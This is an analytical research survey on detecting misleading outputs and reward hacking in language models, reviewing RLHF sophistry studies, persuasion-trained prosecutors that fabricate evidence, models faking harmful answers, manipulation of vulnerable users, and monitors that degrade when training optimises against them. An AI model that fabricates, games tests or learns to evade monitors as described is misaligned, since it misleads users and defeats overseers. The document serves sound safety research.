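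The programs misled people differently. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a queue the right change. The untrained model's solution referred to the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the evaluator quickly spotted the error. The trained model's solution was also wrong, but it didn't contain that error and passed all five of the evaluator's tests, so the evaluator accepted it. In general, the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, and the training had rewarded passing simple tests.

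These programs may have convinced people because they were closer to being right, which fits some of the cases Wen and colleagues describe. In one, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the untrained model's passed none. But in another, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote and only 26.8% of the full suite, while the untrained model's failed the evaluator's first test and passed 58.3% of the suite. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them which pattern is more common.

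### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). They had planned to build on it, and began by re-running the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the proxy reward rose during training and accuracy didn't. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the released checkpoint from before preference training chose B in 88.5% of cases.

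A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens during training, although the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened one and the question, and asked whether the shortened version still had enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86 to 88% of cases. The language model therefore had to guess most of the time, and guessing between two options produces an accuracy near 50%.

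The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it could not detect invented quotations. Its score could reflect how convincing an argument sounded, but hardly whether the argument was correct. Under these conditions, a language model can raise its reward by guessing an answer and inventing good support for it, which is very close to what the evaluators saw.

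Chandna and colleagues then fixed the pipeline and trained again. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama-2, which can't read texts that long, with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had it answer first and then justify its choice. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward and true correctness now increased together.

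This is good evidence that the original pipeline was a poor test of whether preference training improves accuracy. It is weaker evidence about what causes misleading answers, because several things changed at once. To separate them, Chandna and colleagues kept the new base model and prompts but again shortened the stories and withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy fell back to near chance, so access to the story clearly matters for learning to answer correctly, but the reward hacking didn't return. Elsewhere, the re-examination attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which this run contradicts. Either the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove it.

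The prompts are a plausible explanation. They describe a checking system that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust quotations that don't. The original reward model had no such help. With it, the reward model should give fabricated quotations lower scores even if it can't read the story. Chandna and colleagues, working on an academic budget, didn't test the prompts and the base model separately. Each run took about three days on eight A100 processors.

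The re-examination also defines reward hacking differently, as the proxy reward going up while true accuracy goes down. A model whose arguments grew more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near 50% wouldn't meet this definition, although it would fit what Wen and colleagues reported. Testing whether the arguments had become more misleading would require human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. So we don't know how often evaluators would accept the repaired model's remaining wrong answers, which would be fewer but could each still be as convincing as before.

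They also re-ran only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model lacked the story too, so the same objection applies to it. The objection doesn't apply to programming, where the proxy ran real tests and didn't depend on reading any text. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in 30 to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. Programming is therefore the best remaining evidence from the original study, though it had only ten evaluators.

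### Whether the flaws were part of the design

The version posted in December 2025 includes a reply from the original authors, who stand by their conclusion. They describe the trained models as model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that it can be studied, and say the flaws in the rewards were deliberate. They say they did not intend the models to deceive human evaluators, and never prompted for such deception, fine-tuned on examples of it or explicitly rewarded it. They argue that fooling a person is different enough from fooling a reward model to call the result unintended.

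The disagreement is partly about what has to be unintended. In the original paper, Wen and colleagues classified an earlier study as intended sophistry because its researchers had built flawed rewards that guided the model toward known misleading behaviours. Their own rewards didn't target a particular behaviour, which supports the reply. But they also presented their pipeline as standard practice, so readers would reasonably assume its flaws were those of ordinary preference training. Using a reward model to judge arguments about a story without being given the story is a much more specific flaw. The paper did not make this clear. An appendix table omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave the language model a shortened version.

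The original authors reply that their setup is realistic because popular training software commonly truncates text and many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They also say they left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. This second argument is hard to accept because the study's own evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it, so a reward model with no passage is a poor imitation of them. The human judges in the earlier debate study didn't see the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that they had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

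People still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but this changes what we can conclude about the cause. In the question-answering settings, the cause is training on questions the model usually couldn't answer, with a reward that couldn't check the facts. Developers may well create such conditions by accident, for instance when raters judge summaries of documents they haven't read. It is a separate question whether the same thing happens when the reward model and the language model both have the relevant information. The one repaired run suggests that accuracy, at least, can then improve a great deal.

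### When approval or persuasion is the whole reward

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that deployed products have misled people as a result, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than from paid raters. Williams and Carroll (2024) studied user feedback, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll also co-authored the re-examination.) Their models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A spot check could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

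A model can also use more misleading language without making more false statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF on three benchmarks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, four kinds of evasive or misleading language also became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Even a perfect truth probe would not detect paltering. However, these measurements cover style and satisfaction, not how often people accept wrong answers.

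*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* studies a different behaviour, in which models respond to harmful requests with answers that look harmful but don't work. Its appendix compares publicly available models that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning faked answers slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.44). The comparison covers only six checkpoints, so it could have detected only a large difference. Still, it is a reason not to assume that preference training increases every form of dishonesty.

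Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed correctness from the reward altogether. They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. A second plays the juror, and reports a probability of guilt after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward is

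$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief in the defendant's guilt, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third argument, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for correct formatting. The prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest about what it presents, but honesty earns nothing.

The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The hardest juror to persuade began with a 10% belief in guilt. After 100 training steps, each prosecutor raised that belief by an average of 86 percentage points, to nearly complete certainty, compared with 49 and 37 points before training. Fabricated claims also rose during training, from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. Fabrication also increased in two games the models hadn't trained on, where they played an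 estate agent and a nutritionist.

The juror in this study is a poor guide to how people would react. Its instructions state that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true", so, unlike a human juror, it had no reason to reject surveillance footage from a trial held before 1914. The count of fabrications doesn't depend on how realistic the juror is, but it does depend on an automated auditor, and Wei and colleagues used the same model for both roles. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts, but those transcripts came from models before training and models trained with a penalty for misconduct, not from the models that fabricated most.

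Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutor models could recognise that their claims were false. They took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and had the model from every stage judge whether each claim was accurate, with access to the case evidence. Fabrications from later stages were more blatant, in that each model recognised them more easily. But on the same set of claims, models from later stages made more mistakes than earlier ones. All the models were less accurate when they judged a claim mid-trial as the prosecutor than when asked about it separately.

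On this basis, Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are hallucinations rather than deliberate deception. That is plausible, but every claim in the test was false, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would get the same score as one that could no longer tell true claims from false ones. The poorer results in the prosecutor's role could also include some lies, since that role gives the model a reason to defend its claims. Still, the test shows that we can't assume a model will recognise its own fabrications when asked.

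When Wei and colleagues added training on telling real evidence from fabricated evidence, the models became almost perfect at it but still used about as many forbidden tactics per game as before. Penalising those tactics directly cut them by more than half after 200 steps, but the models then gained much less in persuasiveness.

### What a detector would have to find

People accept more wrong answers from models after some kinds of preference training, and the effect can be large. The evidence is strongest when the reward is calculated without information that would expose the error, such as the harder tests for a program or the story a quotation comes from. These experiments don't establish how often this happens when developers train current models with better-informed rewards.

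Misleading outputs were common under the conditions Wen and colleagues studied. In the general-reward setting, about half of the trained model's answers were wrong, and evaluators accepted about 70% of the wrong ones they judged. If that rate holds for all its wrong answers, roughly 35% of all outputs were misleading. About 98% of the detector's flags would then be correct, compared with only 42% when one output in a hundred was misleading. The tasks were deliberately difficult and the models small, so 35% isn't an estimate for deployed systems.

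The more serious difficulty is that the model may not represent such an output as false when it writes it. A model that learned to answer from the first tenth of a story, and chose B nearly every time, may have had no belief about the correct answer for its argument to contradict. It might have represented its fabricated quotations as invented, but the persuasion experiment gives a reason to doubt that too. Its activations might still carry a trace of guessing or fabrication, though not necessarily the one a probe learns from instructed lies. Searching the story for the quoted words is a much simpler way to detect fabricated quotations. It needs no access to the model and would have caught the invented open-access statistics, but it would not flag the real, selectively chosen fragments about the aliens.

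## Detectors tested on preference-trained and reward-hacking models

Wen and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues' contrast-pair probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agents. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own preference-trained models, it did little better than chance at detecting misleading outputs. They concluded that a detector's success on intended sophistry is a poor guide to its success on unintended sophistry, but several other differences between the two tests could explain the failure.

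### What the failed probe can show

For each model, Wen and colleagues reported the best AUROC from their search over layers and training settings. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent, but they described its best score on their own model as "not much better than random guessing".

Reporting the best score favours the probe, which makes the failure more convincing. Even a useless probe will get an AUROC somewhat above 0.5 if its builders try enough versions. When scores have no relation to the label, the AUROC on $m$ bad and $n$ good outputs varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

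$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,m\,n}}.$$

With 100 outputs of each kind, this is about 0.04, and the best of 20 unrelated probes would average about 0.58. (The numbers are only illustrative. Versions of the same probe resemble each other, so searching over them would gain less.)

We can therefore be fairly confident that this recipe didn't transfer to this model. We are much less sure why, because the two tests differ in almost every respect.

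| | Sleeper agent | Model of Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the bad outputs | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Training on a flawed proxy reward |
| What determines whether an output is bad | The year in the prompt | The difficulty of the problem, and luck |
| What is wrong with a bad output | A security hole | A failed test or a wrong answer |
| What the probe has to separate | Prompts with and without the trigger | Correct and incorrect outputs |

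The most important difference may be what the probe has to separate. A sleeper agent has two modes, which a cue in the prompt switches between. Fine-tuning probably makes the model's activations differ greatly between these modes, so many probes could tell them apart. A preference-trained model may have only one mode. If training made it argue persuasively for every answer, right or wrong, a probe for persuasion would give all its answers similar scores. If the probe scored every output around 1 before preference training and around 4 afterwards, it would have detected a real change, but its AUROC for separating the trained model's wrong answers from its right ones would be about 0.5.

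Running the probe on the model from before preference training would reveal such a shift, but Wen and colleagues don't report doing this. Without that test, we also can't attribute the failure to preference training. The probe may have been near chance on the earlier model too, in which case it doesn't detect ordinary errors. That wouldn't be surprising, since the way a model denies being helpful has no obvious connection to a bug in a program. If instead the probe had scored 0.8 before training and 0.5 after, preference training would have removed the signal or changed its form.

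Another useful control would change only the origin of the errors. Researchers could tell Deepseek-Coder to plant bugs in its solutions to the same problems, then run the same probe. If the probe caught the planted bugs but missed the unintended ones, that would be good evidence that the two kinds of sophistry differ internally. If it missed both, the probe would just be unsuited to these programs.

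The probe may also have had no signal to detect. The description of the experiment gives correct and incorrect programs as an example of what the probe scores, but doesn't specify whether the outputs came from the programming model or a question-answering one. If they were answers about stories, the model may have lacked the information it needed. Wen and colleagues list only the question and answer options as its input, and Chandna and colleagues found that the code also included a truncated story. The model may therefore have had no internal representation of the right answer, though this is an inference, because nobody has measured what those models represented. The programming model had a problem description in most cases, but it could still have overlooked its own bugs.

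The label also covers errors that didn't mislead evaluators, who rejected about half of the trained model's wrong programs. Suppose half of the wrong programs are misleading, and a detector scores all of those above every correct program but can't tell the other wrong programs from correct ones. Its AUROC for detecting wrong programs would be $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The probe scored well below this, so the broad label can't fully explain its result.

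### Monitors that learn which model wrote the answer

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained detectors directly on reward hacking in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned two versions each of a Falcon, a Llama and a Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the clean version on Alpaca's everyday instructions and the hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short tasks that state an exploitable scoring rule, with answers that exploit it. The hacking version learned to hack by copying these answers, with no reward encouraging it to find hacks of its own.

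The monitor takes the activation at each token from several layers. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses an activation as features, only a few of which are active at once) converts the activation. After a further compression step, a logistic regression estimates the probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that token $t$ at layer $\ell$ came from the hacking version. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens $T$ and the monitored layers $L$:

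$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}.$$

The monitor flags the answer if this average is at least 0.5. When the model reasons before answering, the average covers the reasoning instead.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on versions it hadn't trained on, whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The average score rose with the share of hacking data in all three families, though it levelled off in Qwen. When they compared the monitor's decisions on these mixed versions with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flags that are correct.

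This is transfer to new models, but the new models share a base and a source of hacks with the old ones. The training label is a bigger concern because it marks every token from the hacking version as a hack, even in a good answer. The two fine-tuning datasets also differ in their tasks and probably in style, so the classifier could learn to detect the effects of School of Reward Hacks on the model without detecting whether a particular answer contains a hack. Either kind of detection could produce a score that rises with the share of hacking data.

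The F1 scores don't settle the matter, because F1 depends on how common hacks are. If a share $\pi$ of answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi},$$

which is already 0.89 when $\pi = 0.8$. A monitor that only recognised a heavily hack-trained version could therefore look accurate. The clean versions get a perfect 1.000, which is hard to interpret, since F1 for detecting hacks is undefined when there are no hacks and no flags. A clearer test would take one mixed version and ask whether its hacks score higher than its good answers.

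The timing of the signal also differed between model families. During chain-of-thought reasoning, Llama's scores started high and declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor meant to interrupt a suspicious answer early might work for Llama but react too late for Qwen.

### Labelling what the program does

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead labelled individual attempts by what the code did. They gave Qwen3-8B competitive-programming problems and up to three turns to solve each one, with feedback from visible tests. The model could edit the tests in one setting but not in the other. A judge, GPT-5.4, looked for shortcuts in the final files, such as a weakened test or a program that printed hard-coded expected outputs. A simple rule assigned labels to the attempts least likely to contain a shortcut. The dataset has 173,561 attempts, and a human auditor agreed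 with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

The model had permission to take these shortcuts. Both system prompts instructed it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version also stated that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. When an early prompt stated only that the tests were read-only, the model took no shortcuts in 160 attempts. A program that uses a permitted shortcut doesn't deceive the person who wrote the prompt, although it could mislead someone who sees only the test results.

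If shortcuts are more common on hard problems, a detector can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard problems. To control for this, Jiang and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each problem that had both honest and shortcut attempts, then averaged the results.

The main activation detector applies a linear probe to each token's activations at two layers and averages the eight highest token scores. Its average AUROC was 0.987 on problems absent from its training data. With a threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 92% of all shortcuts, but only 71% of those taken where the model could edit the tests.

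A logistic regression with no access to activations did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.985. It used 22 features of the final files, such as whether the expected outputs appeared in the code. Combining these features with activations raised the AUROC to 0.997. The text was so informative partly because the model rarely hid what it was doing. In the read-only setting, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment.

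An evaluator who read such a comment would be unlikely to accept the program as a real solution. By contrast, the function for the second-largest number would probably count as a *negative* example here, because it is a genuine attempt with a bug and the judge had a category for honest but wrong programs. A perfect detector of shortcuts should give that function a low score, even though it misled the user.

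#### Changing only the label

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained two sets of detectors using the same model, problems and activations, changing only the training label. One set learned to detect every attempted shortcut, and the other only successful exploits, meaning shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The researchers then tested both sets on detecting attempted shortcuts in the setting with editable tests.

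| Detector | AUROC after training on attempts | AUROC after training on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Activations, averages and last tokens | 0.962 | 0.303 |
| Activations after asking "Did you respond truthfully?" | 0.990 | 0.149 |
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 |

Three of the four detectors trained on successes ranked honest attempts as more suspicious than shortcuts, largely because of how the data was labelled. The training data for editable tests contained 11,003 attempted shortcuts, but only 294 met the definition of success, so the other 10,709 counted as good behaviour in training. The ranking was still reversed when the researchers trained on editable tests alone and gave both kinds of detector the same number of positive examples.

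The same thing could have happened with the probe on the preference-trained model. Its label changed from "the prompt contains the trigger" to "the output is incorrect", and the model and task changed too. The table shows that changing the label alone can invert a nearly perfect ranking.

#### Less permission, then a real reward

The detectors transferred well when Jiang and colleagues removed the explicit permission to cheat from the prompts. In the read-only setting, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). Without retraining or a new threshold, the activation detectors caught 70% to 87% of those 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of honest attempts. With editable tests, deleting "by any means necessary" barely changed the model's behaviour, and it still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts. The detectors caught 76% to 96% of these, but their false positive rate rose from 1% to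 between 1.5% and 3%. The prompts still made passing the tests the goal, so these results don't show whether the detectors transfer to hacks that the prompt doesn't encourage.

To study hacks that arise under reward, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning. It earned 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, in the read-only setting. After this training began, between 82% and 91% of passing solutions on held-out problems used a shortcut. (The prompt again permitted shortcuts, so the reward strengthened a behaviour that the instructions had already suggested.) In other runs, the researchers subtracted a penalty based on a detector:

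$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is the reward for passing, $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A detector used as a training signal can lose its validity, because training may reward bad outputs that the detector misses, as Cundy and Gleave found in 2025.

Over 240 steps of training that used a detector based on word frequencies, the detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Most of the remaining shortcuts no longer had comments, and the share of passing solutions that cheated rose back to 46%. An activation detector that was not used in the training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

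That result is encouraging for activation detectors. The detector was trained on permitted shortcuts before reward training, and it still worked after reward training had changed the model and the style of its code and removed many of the textual clues. But the model was still taking the same kinds of shortcut under the same permissive prompt, so the test does not show whether the detector would catch a different kind of hack.

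Using an activation detector as the penalty also worked when the penalty was large. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, shortcuts made up 1% to 5% of passing solutions. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they made up 81%, even though the detector gave them an average score of 0.88. The detector was catching the shortcuts, but the penalty was too small to discourage them. A detected shortcut still received a reward of about $1 - 0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.56$, while a failed attempt received slightly less than zero.

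### Transfer between collections of hacks

Detecting permitted shortcuts is easier than general monitoring, which would require recognising hacks the monitor's developers hadn't collected. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RH-Detect* using language models that read transcripts, so their results concern judges rather than probes. They converted eleven public datasets to a common format and used six of them, with 5,021 outputs, in their main detection experiments.

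Six language models first acted as judges without extra training. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Four of them were at least 98% accurate on reward tampering, where the hack disabled part of the program that checked the answer. The six judges are mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. But their success suggests that a careful reader could spot many of the hacks, which makes those hacks poor stand-ins for misleading outputs.

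The judges did worse on long transcripts of AI agents using tools. On the two datasets of this kind, MALT and TRACE, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their true positive rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. These two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and types of hack, so tool use may not be the cause.

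Quan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer "yes" for a hack and "no" for a clean output. In each run, they trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth. They scored each output as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

| Dataset left out of training | Task | How the hacks arose | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
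| Countdown-Code | Arithmetic puzzles with an editable checker | No instruction to hack | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | Code and literary questions | Elicited | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | Computation with a readable answer file | Elicited | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | Software and research by agents | Both kinds | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | Software engineering by agents | Elicited | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Tasks with an exploitable scoring rule | Elicited | 0.869 | 0.729 |

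Training the detector on other hacks helped with five of the six datasets, and the average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. On School of Reward Hacks, however, the trained detector did worse than the untrained model. All the hacks for Wilhelm and colleagues' monitors came from this dataset, so their success on it may be weak evidence that they can detect other kinds of hacks. A follow-up with reinforcement learning avoided the drop, but its gain of 0.018 over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

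Ranking improved after fine-tuning, but the predicted probabilities became less reliable. The average negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.55 to 1.37. A detector can therefore rank more hacks above clean outputs while becoming more confident in some of its errors, which makes its scores harder to use with a fixed threshold.

Changing the format was more damaging. Detectors that scored nearly perfectly on new examples in the format they were trained on did worse on the other format than before training. A detector trained on free-form outputs scored 0.997 on that format, but its score on multiple-choice answers fell from 0.587 to 0.445. One trained on multiple-choice answers scored 0.999 on that format, but its score on free-form outputs fell from 0.783 to 0.492. Only the multiple-choice data included flattery and agreement with a user's mistaken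 views, so we can't separate the effect of changing the format from the effect of changing the behaviours.

Most of this evidence still concerns intended hacks. The four datasets with only elicited hacks contribute 4,268 of the 5,021 outputs, or 85%. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the hacks in Countdown-Code without being told to cheat, and some of the hacks in MALT also arose without such an instruction. Earlier reward training may have encouraged this behaviour, but the transcripts aren't enough to establish that. None of the comparisons uses the same model before and after preference training.

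### Fake answers that judges accepted

The hacks in these datasets are often easy to see in the transcript. By contrast, the models' fake answers to harmful requests in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested. The monitors were meant to identify successful jailbreaks, so they counted the fake answers as real safety failures. Linear probes on the models' activations detected the fake answers reliably.

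Researchers trained the probes on sentences stating simple facts, under honest and dishonest instructions. The probes transferred to longer answers that the models wrote themselves, without an instruction to fake anything. Because it is hard to establish whether dangerous instructions would work, the researchers also tested the probes on tasks with verifiable outcomes. They then used the probes' directions to change the models' activations during writing, to test whether a direction affects the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

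This success shows that probes trained on intended dishonesty don't always fail on the unintended kind. A likely reason is that a model that fakes a dangerous answer is responding to a conflict between the request and its safety training. Its activations may then reflect an intention to give a false answer, which resembles what the probe learned from dishonest instructions. A model that writes a program with an overlooked bug needn't have any such intention.

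The fake answers also may not come from preference training, since the study compared six checkpoints and found no significant difference between models with and without it. So we can't infer from the probe's success how it would score the second-largest function.

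## Error detectors moved from one task to another

A correctness probe predicts whether an answer is right, regardless of what the model intended. To train one, researchers collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, label each one right or wrong, and fit a classifier to the model's activations. Such a probe suits the second-largest function better than a lie detector does, because its labels don't depend on whether the model noticed the problem with repeated numbers. The match isn't perfect, because these datasets include many wrong answers that nobody would believe.

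The method requires known solutions, but the tasks where people most need help usually don't have them. A developer would therefore want to train the probe on questions that are easy to check and then use it on harder work.

### Negated statements

Early truth probes failed after much smaller changes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements on six topics, such as cities and animals, as Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recount in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. The probe failed Levinstein and Herrmann's test on negated statements.

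A hypothetical model with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city is in the country and −2 if it isn't, whatever the statement claims. The probe's weights are the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

| Statement | Activation | Score after training on the first two rows | Score after training on all four |
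|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodar is in Russia (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Krasnodar is in South Africa (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Krasnodar is not in Russia (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Krasnodar is not in South Africa (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

Training the probe on affirmative statements alone gives weights of (2, 4), with the larger weight on the number whose meaning reverses under negation. Training it on all four rows gives weights of (2, 0), and the probe then ranks every statement correctly. This is why Bürger and colleagues' training set mixes affirmative and negated statements.

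Haller and colleagues checked whether the earlier failure came from the model's activations. They trained and tested a non-linear probe on negated statements, and it did as well as on the originals. The model had therefore represented the truth of negated statements, and the failure came from the probe's training set. A developer can fix such a failure by adding examples, but only after noticing which variation was missing.

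### Ten datasets and a baseline without activations

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between much more varied tasks. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-text answers to questions from ten datasets, and trained logistic regressions to predict which answers were right.

Their first finding was that the choice of token matters a great deal. Earlier probes mostly used the end of the answer or the end of the question. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct, so Orgad and colleagues read the activation at its last token. A search, or a second prompt to a language model, locates that token. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct when the probe trained and tested on the same dataset:

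| Dataset | End of question | End of response | Exact answer | Lowest logit, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Math (word problems) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Winobias (which profession a pronoun refers to) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande (pronouns that need common sense) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA with the source documents | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
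| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The last column is a baseline that ignores activations. It uses the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer, where a token's logit is the raw score the model gives it before converting scores to probabilities. A low value means the model had low confidence in at least one part of the answer.

It isn't obvious how to apply the exact-answer method to a program, because the error may not be in any single token. The second-largest function, for example, is wrong only because it omits a call to `set`, sorting `nums` instead of `set(nums)`.

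Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. They made two choices that favour transfer. They picked the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and they scored each probe by

$$\max(\text{AUROC},\, 1 - \text{AUROC}),$$

so a probe that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.30 scored 0.70. A developer with no labelled errors from the new task couldn't do either of these things.

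Most of the scores were above 0.5, but the lowest-logit baseline accounted for most of this apparent transfer. The baseline scored 0.75 on TriviaQA, for example, and 0.71 on the word problems. Probes trained on other datasets rarely beat it, and they did so mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as the three factual recall datasets, or the two pronoun datasets and one about whether one sentence follows from another.

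Success on the pronoun datasets is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline there is close to chance and a probe can beat it with a mediocre score. A probe that only equals the baseline could still be useful if it catches different errors. Combining the two scores would show whether adding the probe detects errors better than the baseline alone.

One comparison in these experiments bears on preference training. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the answer tokens detected the base Mistral model's errors about as well as the activation probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.84). For the instruction-tuned version, the probability's AUROC was only 0.74, while the probe's was 0.85. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model's word probabilities a worse guide to its errors without removing the information from its activations. If so, probes would remain useful after tuning, but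 the evidence is limited. Orgad and colleagues trained a new probe for each version and prompted the two versions differently, and instruction tuning isn't always preference training. For Llama 3, the probability's AUROC also fell much less, from 0.82 before tuning to 0.79 after.

### New domains and new wording

Later studies mostly agree that transfer is poor, though they disagree about how poor. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tests, across six domains, detectors that use individual neurons. It reports an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and concludes that hallucination is a family of processes that differ by domain.

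*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares the directions that correctness probes learn. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and transfer worked only between probes that pointed in similar directions. "Orthogonal" somewhat overstates the first result, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to zero. Probes can also point in different directions without relying on signals specific to their tasks. If two components of the activation both tracked correctness perfectly on both tasks, one probe could use only the first and another only the second. The probes would be orthogonal, but each would still work on the other's task. The failed transfers are therefore better evidence of separate signals than the angles are.

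*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Its detector uses several layers and trains on both ordinary and perturbed examples. It lost only 5 to 16 percentage points when moved to a new domain, and it beat probability-based baselines by 20 to 30 points. Its lead over those baselines conflicts with what Orgad and colleagues found about their own baseline, but the new domains appear to be other kinds of question answering, where Orgad and colleagues also saw some transfer. The scores are areas under a precision-recall curve, which depend on how common the positive examples are, so we can't compare this loss directly with the fall of 0.22 in AUROC for neurons.

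Wording can affect a probe's performance even when the facts stay the same. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so the results don't measure transfer between versions. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROCs on simple statements started at 0.96 or more and fell as the text became less predictable to the model. On exam questions, AUROCs fell about as steeply for the questions the model answered correctly in their original wording as for the whole set.

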